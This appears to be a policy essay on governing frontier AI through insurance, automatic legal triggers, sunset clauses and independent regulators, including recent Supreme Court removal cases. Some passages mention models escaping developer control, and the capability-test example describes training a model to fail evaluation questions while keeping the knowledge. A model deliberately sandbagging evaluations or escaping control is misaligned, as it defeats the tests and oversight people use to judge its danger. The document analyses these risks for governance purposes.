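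Insurers can use near misses this way only if they hear about them. Companies have little reason to publicize their failures, so Schwarcz and Wolff think better data will probably require a legal duty to report. For disasters without precedent, Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would make insurers think about the danger, but it wouldn't show them which developers are careful.

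### When Trout expects insurance to help

Trout (2025) finds considerable room for insurers to improve safety in frontier AI. Developers are racing for a dominant share of the market. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefits, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect unlikely catastrophes.

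Trout doesn't think developers' inability to pay is the main problem. He estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, which the largest technology companies could pay themselves. Insurance would therefore correct the problem in the worked example mainly at smaller developers. The example's $40 billion policy is also twice what Trout thinks the market could provide.

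He expects the largest benefit from insuring against catastrophes that injure outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. Developers already have a reason to avoid harming customers, who can switch to a competitor, but outsiders have no business to withdraw.

Insurers would also need conditions that make preventing harm practical and worthwhile. An insurer with a few large customers can afford to study each one closely, and a high policy limit gives it a strong reason to, because it can't rely on learning from claims after the fact. A specialist insurer with little competition can demand more of its customers and keep more of the benefit from its safety research. Clear, strict liability leaves less for lawyers to argue about, so reducing harm becomes a better way to reduce claims.

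Trout concludes that a single specialist insurer should cover the few major developers for catastrophes, and that this probably won't happen unless the government requires the insurance. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a captive (an insurer the developer owns), because a captive is not independent enough to restrain its owner. He doesn't estimate how much safer this would make AI, and he concedes that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has thought of.

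### AIUC-1 and a mutual insurer

AIUC has written a standard, AIUC-1, that could help insurers judge how careful an AI company is. It sets security and reliability requirements for AI agents, and AIUC combines it with audits and insurance that covers problems such as jailbreaks and data leaks. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported in September that AIUC had raised $40 million.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* why AI companies would take part. Small companies that sell AI products often need insurance to win business customers, and the insurer can require safeguards before covering them. Weil prefers insurers to auditors paid by developers because an insurer loses money if it approves an unsafe product. But AIUC-1 mainly addresses failures that harm a company's own customers, where Trout's analysis suggests that insurance adds least.

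In September 2026, the same three writers proposed an arrangement closer to the one Trout prefers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Frontier developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. All three have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, where Kvist is chief executive and Trout is an employee.

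Each member would pay a premium based on its risk and the scale of its activity. Members would have a reason to watch one another because they would help pay for one another's accidents. They also have technical expertise that ordinary insurers lack. Similarly, each American nuclear operator can owe money after another's accident. According to the blog aashishreddy, this shared liability is partly why the operators created their self-policing body.

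Trout argues that a mutual would be more independent than a captive, since no single developer would control its board. But the developers would control it together, and they would have no financial reason to care about harm that neither they nor the mutual would pay for. If a mutual provided the $40 billion of cover in the worked example, $40 billion of the accident's damage would still be unpaid. Members might also hide incidents from one another to protect trade secrets.

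A mutual could start without a new statute. Federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. Trout suggests the government signal that it won't challenge the project.

Developers may still prefer to stay out of a mutual, although many of the largest US law firms have formed mutuals despite competing fiercely. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to push developers to join by making the whole industry share liability for damage that one developer can't pay for. If they refused, Trout would have the government require catastrophe insurance and make insurers provide it through a joint company, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

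## Can a law act without anyone deciding to use it?

Legislators can try to make a decision years ahead by writing a self-executing trigger into law. For example, a law could require a developer to withdraw any model that fails a particular safety test, without anyone having to make a new decision. By contrast, a lawsuit requires a victim to sue, and a risk-based premium requires an insurer to examine its customer closely.

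Triggers are one response to the commitment problem. Legislators write the rule before they know whose product it will stop, and the rule stays in force if the government does nothing afterwards. Anyone who wants to cancel it has to act, usually in public.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger depends on a quantity that somebody has to measure. It also has a threshold, a consequence for crossing it, and usually a way to avoid that consequence. Each of these parts can give people back some choice over what the law does. Under one such trigger, in force since 1992, US regulators must close banks that have almost run out of equity, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses first.

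| Part | In the bank rule | Where a choice comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Equity as a share of assets | The figure depends on what the bank's loans are worth, which is a matter of judgment |
| Measurer | The bank reports the figure and examiners check it | The bank can flatter the figure and the examiner can go along |
| Threshold | 2% | Regulators chose the number, within limits that Congress set |
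| Consequence | Closure within 90 days | Regulators can do something else if they explain in writing why it would work better |
| Way out | The bank raises more money | Regulators judge whether its plan to do so is believable |

No trigger removes all of these choices. How much they matter depends on who makes them and how much that person wants to avoid the consequence.

### Medicare's fee cuts

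In 1997, Congress created one of the best-known American triggers to control spending on doctors by Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. A formula set a spending target that grew roughly in line with the economy. If spending exceeded the target, the formula lowered doctors' fees.

The first cut, of about 5%, took effect in 2002. Doctors were furious, and their patients worried about finding anyone who would treat them. Congress blocked the cut due in 2003, and between then and 2014 it passed 17 laws to hold off the cuts. Most of these laws left the underlying targets alone, so the overspending piled up and the next scheduled cut grew. By early 2015 doctors faced a cut of about 21%. Congress repealed the formula that April, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate. (It later repealed a Medicare cost-control board too, before the board had any members.)

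The formula still had some use. Congress usually gave doctors a freeze or a small raise instead of the cut, and it paid for most of the postponements with savings elsewhere. But each time Congress postponed a cut, it became harder to let the next one take effect.

### Automatic budget cuts

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a falling limit on the federal deficit, from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than $10 billion, the president had to cut spending by a formula, half from defense and half from other programs.

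Congress gave the final calculation to the Comptroller General, who heads its auditing agency. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It held that calculating the cuts amounted to executing the law, because it required judgments about the economy and about what the law meant, and that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. Under the act's fallback, Congress would have to vote for the cuts, so they would no longer be automatic.

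In 1987 Congress gave the calculation to the president's budget office and moved the deadline for balancing the budget to 1993. The test still used a forecast of the deficit, so optimistic assumptions could satisfy it, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out larger. The limit for 1990 was $100 billion, but the deficit was about $221 billion. That year the law called for cuts of more than $80 billion, and Congress replaced the fixed limits instead of accepting the cuts.

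Congress tried again in 2011 with a trigger that was supposed to be too unpleasant to use. A committee of 12 legislators had to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. Otherwise, automatic cuts would fall on defense, which Republicans wanted to protect, and on domestic programs, which Democrats wanted to protect. The committee failed to agree. Congress postponed the cuts for two months, and then about $85 billion of them took effect in March 2013.

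This trigger fired because the parties couldn't agree on a replacement, even though both disliked the cuts. But when unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began delaying flights that April, Congress agreed within days to let the aviation agency move money around. Four later budget deals softened the spending limits, while Congress has repeatedly extended a 2% cut in Medicare payments.

Pay-as-you-go laws, which Congress passed in 1990 and 2010, order automatic cuts if new tax and benefit laws together add to the deficit. By the end of 2025, no such cut had ever taken effect. In December 2017, for example, the president signed a tax cut worth roughly $1.5 trillion and, on the same day, a separate law that excluded it from the count. The threat of cuts can still influence legislators even if the cuts never happen, and legislators did mostly offset the cost of new measures in the early and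 mid-1990s. They became less disciplined about this once the budget reached a surplus.

### Closing failing banks

The bank rule, known as prompt corrective action, has taken effect more reliably. Congress adopted it in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings institutions stay open for years and the cleanup had cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. A bank whose capital falls below the minimum must submit a plan to raise more and limit its growth. Further losses bring harsher controls, and once capital falls to 2% of assets, the deadline for closure starts to run.

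More than 400 banks failed between 2008 and 2011, and regulators used the rule heavily. But the Government Accountability Office found in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it.

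The main reason was that the law relied on a bank's reported equity, which falls only after the bank admits that its loans have gone bad. That can be long after it made them. Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, still counted as well capitalized when regulators closed it in September 2008.

Measurement failed too. In May 2008, an official at the regulator of IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, let the company count $18 million it received that month as though the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top category on paper. IndyMac failed in July, costing the fund more than $10 billion.

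### Why some triggers fire

The bank rule survived and the Medicare formula didn't, although both called for painful losses. Closing a bank mainly hurts its owners and managers, since the fund protects most depositors. The Medicare cut would have hurt nearly every doctor in the country on the same day, and members of Congress heard from them.

The bank rule also differs from the budget and Medicare triggers in who can stop it. A regulator applies the bank rule to one bank at a time, without a vote in Congress, and can tell an angry owner that the law leaves little choice. The legislators who wrote the budget and Medicare triggers knew when each would take effect and could rewrite it. They left a trigger alone mainly when they couldn't agree on an alternative, as in 2013.

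Size matters as well. Congress has tolerated a 2% cut in Medicare payments for years but would not accept one of 21%.

If a trigger stopped one frontier developer's model, the politics might resemble those of a bank closure. Customers could move to a competitor, which would have little reason to ask Congress to save its rival. But the leading developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of one another. If several crossed the same threshold, the whole industry and most of its customers would want the rule changed, as the doctors did.

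### Thresholds based on training compute

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known trigger in AI law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common estimate of this quantity is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies.

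The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties begin without any official finding that the model is dangerous. But the Commission still makes some decisions. If the developer argues that its model is an exception, the Commission decides whether to agree. It can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Crossing the threshold does not by itself take a model off the market, and officials have to act before a developer is penalized for ignoring its duties.

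Compute is a convenient trigger because it is easy to calculate in advance, but it measures danger only indirectly. California's 2025 safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it called that figure an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead proposes 10²⁵, limited to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

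A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model.

The FRONTIER Act could make this worse. Under the bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, a Commerce Department official must review the 10²⁶ threshold at least every two years and may raise it but not lower it. Raising it would exempt developers of models that have become ordinary. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis of the bill, recommends letting the official lower it instead.

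### Writing if-then conditions into law

Several developers have promised to add particular safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if it shows a dangerous ability. A law could make these promises binding. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to set out in advance when they would shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

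The FRONTIER Act is milder. A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework that identifies its risk thresholds and explains how it decides whether to release a model. Each violation of the framework could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

That would give a company's promises legal force, but the company would still decide much of what counts as a trigger. It could also revise its framework as a deadline approached, as long as it published a justification within 30 days and met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. $1 million a day is about $30 million a month, which a developer might willingly pay to keep selling a model that earns $1 billion a month.

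The bill's standard for adequate safety would also require judgment, because someone would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the standard leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with the company that profits from it.

One step is close to automatic. If the licensed auditor of one of the largest developers finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend the model but, as the Canary Institute points out, does not have to. The institute estimates that roughly five developers have such auditors.

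If the secretary does order a stop, the order expires without any further decision. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final order after 90. To renew a final order, the secretary must make a new written finding based on the facts at that time. These limits protect developers from an order that continues only because nobody reviews it. They also mean that a distracted or understaffed department could let a dangerous model return by missing a deadline.

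### The 50-casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

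Nothing would happen automatically when a model crossed the threshold set by these numbers. The threshold limits when officials may act. Even above it, the Commerce Department would have to choose to go to court and persuade a federal judge to block the model. The draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model.

As in the FRONTIER Act, the automatic part is a duty to report. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that the 72 hours would start when the evaluator finished its assessment, not when the danger first appeared, so a slow assessment would delay the warning.

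Such a limit makes sense if the main worry is that government will act erratically. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without detailing its security concern. Under the draft, the department would have had to explain the danger to a judge. It would probably have lost if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

The same limit doesn't help when a government fails to act, and it makes acting harder for a government that wants to. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI publication Transformer, said the draft makes a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act does. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same casualty and damage figures, but it would let the secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. The draft also fits poorly with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Anthropic asks for more power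 to block dangerous models than existing law or proposals in Congress provide. After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the draft's language on preempting state laws.

### A trigger for dangerous capabilities, worked through

Suppose Congress passed a law with an automatic trigger. The law names a 200-question test of the practical knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. If a model answers at least 60% of the questions correctly, its developer must stop offering it until an approved laboratory certifies that the safeguards work.

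The result depends partly on luck. A model that would answer 62% of all such questions correctly has about a 25.5% chance of scoring below 60% on any 200 of them. If its developer can run the test five times with fresh questions and report only the lowest score, the chance of escaping rises to about 77%:

*1 − (1 − 0.255)⁵ ≈ 0.77*

Congress could instead use the highest of the five scores. But then a model whose true rate is 58% would have about an 84% chance of being stopped, even though that rate is below the threshold. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to stop a model that is below the threshold or to miss one that is above it. A longer test would make both mistakes less likely.

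The developer has other ways to lower the score. The same model can do much better when testers give it tools, several attempts and careful instructions, so less thorough testing will find less danger. The developer could also train the model to fail the kinds of questions on the test while leaving related knowledge in place. Or it could avoid the law by keeping the model for its own staff, since the law covers only models offered to others. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does cover internal use.

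Delaying the rule might be easier still. The developer could sue, arguing that the test is unscientific, and ask a judge to suspend the rule during the case. If the government never approved a laboratory, certification would be impossible, and pressure would grow to waive the requirement. Once the test's questions leaked or no longer reflected real dangers, an official or legislator would have to choose a new test, which might be easier to pass.

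Even if none of this happened, Congress could repeal the law. Repeal would look reckless and gain legislators little until a popular model failed. Then millions of customers would lose a product, its developer would lose revenue, and some people would warn that China was catching up. Senate rules would make repeal harder, since opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. But Congress often postpones laws by adding provisions to spending bills that it can't easily refuse to pass.

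The first postponement would make later ones more likely, for the same reason as in Medicare. Suppose Congress suspends the rule for a year and four more models cross the threshold. Letting the rule take effect again would then mean withdrawing five models instead of one, when many businesses already rely on them.

Borrowing several features of the bank rule would make this trigger sturdier. A score of 40% could require stronger security, 50% could restrict the model to vetted customers, and only 60% would halt it. The early steps would burden developers less, so they would provoke less resistance and give everyone practice at obeying the rule. An outside laboratory could draw the questions, run the test once and publish the score on a fixed date. Someone would still have to update the test, but they wouldn't have to decide whether to halt a particular company's product.

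### Laws that end by themselves

A trigger keeps operating if Congress is deadlocked, but a law with a sunset clause expires on its end date unless Congress renews it. Supporters of sunset clauses usually argue that they force legislators to reconsider a rule once they know more. That is attractive in a field that changes as fast as AI, but it requires a legislature that can act.

The federal assault weapons ban shows how a law can expire this way. In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban, as an amendment to a bill that would shield gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the amended bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal. The ban expired that September without either chamber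 having to vote to end it, and Congress passed the liability shield without the ban the following year.

A law can lapse even when few people object to what it does. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust and other liability when they share information about hacking threats. It expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November until the end of January, and later gave it another short extension. In June 2026 Roll Call reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were helping to hold up a long-term renewal. That dispute left companies unsure whether they could safely share warnings.

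Other temporary laws become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from taxing internet access. It renewed the ban repeatedly, sometimes after a lapse, and removed the end date in 2016. The ban preempted state law, and internet companies and their customers had good reason to keep asking for it.

### A sunset on safety duties and a sunset on preemption

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, combines safety duties for developers with preemption of state laws on AI development. It would end the transparency duties, outside audits and preemption three years after enactment unless Congress renews them.

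It matters a great deal that all three end together. If Congress then fails to act, the outcome depends on which parts had an end date:

| What expires after three years | What remains if Congress does nothing | Who needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties only | States still can't regulate AI development, and the federal duties are gone | People who want safety rules |
| Preemption only | Federal duties remain and states can add their own | Developers who want one national standard |
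| Both, as in the draft | Federal duties end and state laws apply again | Both groups |
| Neither | Federal duties and preemption both remain | Anyone who wants a change |

Developers would benefit from delay if only the safety duties expired. If only preemption expired, delay would hurt them, because they would have to ask Congress for an extension and legislators could demand stronger safety rules in return. If both expired together, neither side could count on deadlock to get everything it wants, though developers might be happier than safety advocates if the states' laws were weak.

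The draft's duties would also have been short-lived. Developers would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor, leaving about two years of audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the draft authorized $100 million a year for the supervising agency from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Preemption, by contrast, would have worked from the first day because it needs no staff or budget.

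*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the draft was the best federal framework yet but would have done more harm than good as written. Its three-year preemption would have blocked the stronger state laws that Bullock expects in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as risks become harder to deny. Trout and colleagues estimated that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 500-fold before the states could act. Bullock also worries that Congress could lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely, since federal laws have been much harder to pass than state ones.

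The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It narrows the draft's preemption of state law but drops the end date. ARI points out that preemption would begin at once, while the market for private auditors would take years to set up. The Canary Institute adds that the preemption does not depend on the federal transparency duties, so if a court struck down those duties, perhaps on free speech grounds, states could remain barred from replacing them.

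A trigger could deal with both objections. Congress could have preemption begin only after licensed auditors complete their first assessments of the largest developers, and end if a court blocks the federal duties or the audits stop for more than six months. Developers that wanted a single national standard would have a reason to press for a working audit system, and an administration that left the auditing office empty would return regulatory authority to the states.

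## Could an AI regulator be as independent as a central bank?

A trigger fixes a decision years in advance, so it works badly when something happens that legislators didn't foresee. They can instead leave the decision open and give it to someone with less incentive to decide badly. Most rich countries have done this with interest rates. Politicians appoint the people who run the central bank and often set its goal, but they can't order it to cut rates before an election.

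An AI regulator with the same protection as a central bank could hold back a dangerous model even if the president wanted it released. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court made such a regulator much harder to create.

### Why politicians gave up control of interest rates

The flood-plain example of the commitment problem comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. The paper also uses patents as an example. Once a company has invented something, society would gain if everyone could copy it immediately. But if companies expected governments to allow that, they would invent less.

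The main example is inflation. An unexpected rise in prices can reduce unemployment for a while, because the wages employers have already agreed to pay now cost them less in real terms. A government is therefore tempted to promise stable prices and then create more money than it said it would. Workers and companies know this and build inflation into wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs.

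Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a simple formula for the cost to society in each period:

*cost = (a/2) × π² − b × (π − πᵉ)*

Here *π* is inflation and *πᵉ* is the inflation people expected. The number *a* measures how harmful inflation is, and *b* measures how much society gains from surprise inflation. Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing *π = b/a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, that means 4% inflation.

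| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises 0%, people believe it, and it keeps its word | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The government promises 0%, people believe it, and it cheats | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| People expect the government to cheat, and it does | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| People expect the government to cheat, but it keeps its word | 4% | 0% | 16 |

Whatever people expect, the government does better by choosing 4%. People work this out, so the country ends up in the third row, although everyone would prefer the first.

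A government can be restrained by concern for its reputation. Suppose it loses the public's trust for one year whenever it breaks a promise about inflation. An official who cares about next year 60% as much as this year could then credibly promise 1% inflation, but not zero. Someone who cared less about the future would have to promise higher inflation to be believed, and a politician close to an election may care very little about the future.

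*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) suggests appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who considers inflation twice as harmful would choose 2%, which lowers society's loss from 8 to 2. But this banker would also respond badly to shocks, for example by refusing to tolerate some inflation when a war or an oil crisis made it worthwhile. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

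The AI equivalent would be a regulator who worries more about catastrophe than most voters do. Developers would expect the regulator to hold back an unsafe model, so they would prepare earlier. But a regulator who cared only about catastrophe might block a model that companies urgently needed to defend themselves against a cyberattack.

In the 1990s, the economist Bennett McCallum objected that delegating to an independent central bank only moves the commitment problem, because politicians who can create the bank can also overrule it. Rogoff had already answered an earlier form of this criticism in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (1986), arguing that changing the law takes time because there are hearings and debates and opponents can stall. Even a short delay helps with monetary policy if the benefits of surprise inflation are short-lived. It would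 help less with AI, because a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards for a model due in two years needs to know whether the regulator will still be independent then.

### Did independence lower inflation?

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, the economists Alesina and Summers (1993) compared scores for central bank independence with inflation in 16 developed countries. The inflation averages covered 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Alesina and Summers found that countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little evidence that independence affected growth or unemployment.

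Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks scored highest on several indexes of independence, had average inflation of about 5% in the 1970s, while Britain and Italy averaged more than 12%. These figures come from *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review by the Congressional Research Service.

The review also describes the main objection, that public dislike of inflation may produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and would probably have punished any government that let prices soar. If this explains the pattern, a country that copied Germany's central bank, but whose voters were less opposed to inflation, would gain much less. An independent AI regulator might likewise last only where voters would have insisted on strict rules anyway.

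The review also reports that researchers measured several kinds of independence and found that shielding a bank's board from politicians had a negligible effect on inflation. Independence seemed to affect inflation mainly when the bank could refuse to finance the government's deficit. Long terms and protection from dismissal, the features reformers most often want to copy, may therefore matter less than a legal right to refuse such financing. For an AI regulator, the nearest equivalent might be a right to refuse when the military or another agency wants a model approved.

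All these studies compare a small number of countries, and a central bank's legal independence can differ from its independence in practice. The theory is convincing, but the evidence that independence itself lowers inflation is weaker than the simple comparison suggests.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has five main protections. Some would be much harder to give to an AI regulator.

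| Protection | Federal Reserve | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | Seven governors serve 14-year terms that end at different times | Easy to write into law, but members' expertise would go out of date |
| For-cause removal protection | The president needs a good reason to dismiss a governor | Probably unconstitutional if the agency can make or enforce rules |
| Its own revenue | It sets its own budget and pays for it from its earnings | It would need fees from a few developers or money from Congress |
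| A narrow mandate | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Safety, which has no agreed measure |
| Control of its instruments | It can move interest rates through its own transactions | It would have to give orders to companies, which can sue |

The FRONTIER Act would provide almost none of this protection, because it would give the power to suspend a model to the Commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

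A 14-year term suits monetary policy better than AI. An AI expert appointed to such a term in 2012, when modern deep learning was beginning its rapid rise, could have stayed until 2026. Shorter terms would keep the board's knowledge more current but let a president replace its members sooner.

Fees from developers would free a regulator from yearly budget fights, but if five companies paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of its income. Congress could also change the arrangement. It let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. The next year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

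The lack of an agreed measure of success may be a deeper problem. The government publishes inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether the central bank is failing. An AI regulator's main achievement would be that no catastrophe happened, which could also be luck. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2% under a lax regulator and 1% under a strict one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82% under the lax regulator and 90% under the strict one. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of regulator equally likely would, after those ten years, be only about 53% sure that the country had a strict one.

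This makes the regulator hard to defend as well as hard to judge. After several years without a disaster, developers could point to products it had delayed, while its supporters could only argue that it might have prevented a disaster. Counting near misses would provide more information, but developers might hide them. Congress could instead set a maximum acceptable risk, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for reactor accidents in 1986. That requires a credible way to calculate the risk, which exists for reactors but not yet for frontier AI.

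A central bank rarely has to confront a single company when it raises interest rates, because the rise makes borrowing more expensive for everyone. An AI regulator that blocked a model would take one company's product off the market, and that company would have strong reason to go to court and lobby the president. The power to block private products also affects whether the Constitution allows the regulator to be independent.

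### Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about when a president can dismiss the head of an independent agency.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The statute allowed a president to dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

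The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

Roberts described three of the commission's powers as clearly executive: making rules with the force of law, enforcing rules through its own hearings, and suing companies for penalties and other remedies. An effective AI regulator would probably need all three. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that text, history, precedent and 140 years of practice supported Congress. The dissenters warned that presidents could now dismiss the heads of many other agencies. These include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,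 according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

The Court didn't define the limits of executive power. Roberts noted that some bodies only investigate and provide information, which can help Congress legislate. He also left room for functions that the government had traditionally handled outside the executive branch, and named the Federal Reserve as a possible example.

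### Trump v. Cook

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038. A housing official had alleged that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. A lower court allowed Cook to stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

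In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Court held that before dismissing Cook, the president had to tell her the evidence and give her a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet that requirement. It also rejected the government's claim that almost any concern about a governor's conduct would justify dismissal. The misconduct has to suggest that the person is unfit for the job, and can't be an excuse for finding someone more agreeable.

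Roberts treated the Federal Reserve differently mainly because of its history. Congress had chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that presidents didn't control. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the first, wanted it to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", a concern close to what economists now call the commitment problem. Roberts also pointed to the regional reserve banks, which private banks own, and to the danger of casting doubt on an institution the world economy relies on.

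Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that this history doesn't fit the Federal Reserve Board, because those early banks did not regulate anyone, whereas the Board regulates much of the economy. He would have let the president dismiss its governors at will.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case settled. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) describes a ruling about notice and the chance to respond. Paul, Weiss and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) interpret it as also holding that the protection from dismissal is constitutional. DLA Piper reports that the Court placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power.

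The opinion best supports the middle reading. Roberts wrote that the governors' protection is consistent with the Constitution, but he based this on history and never said that the board lacks executive power. The order rested on the lack of notice and a hearing. Four justices dissented, some because they thought the Court should not have addressed the constitutional question so early. The order gives Cook limited security, because Trump can try again with a proper procedure. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that future presidents can also dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully.

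### Could an AI agency fit the exception?

A new AI agency with the power to block models would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*, because it would make rules and enforce them against companies and would have no counterpart from the 1790s.

Congress couldn't easily solve this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed additional regulatory powers that have little connection to monetary policy. AI could cause a financial crisis, so the Fed might be able to oversee how banks use AI. Deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would be much harder to present as monetary policy.

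Congress might have more success with an agency that only tests models and publishes the results. Its work would resemble the investigative and informative work that the Court set apart in *Slaughter*. Customers, insurers and courts could use the agency's findings, and a president who disliked a finding might be unable to dismiss the people responsible for it. But the agency would be weaker if developers could refuse to hand over their models, and giving it more power to compel them would make it look more like a regulator.

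Congress would also take a legal risk if it attached an automatic penalty to the agency's findings. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court treated even the calculation of automatic budget cuts as executing the law. If a failing score from the agency automatically banned a model, a developer could argue that the agency was also executing the law, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss its leaders.

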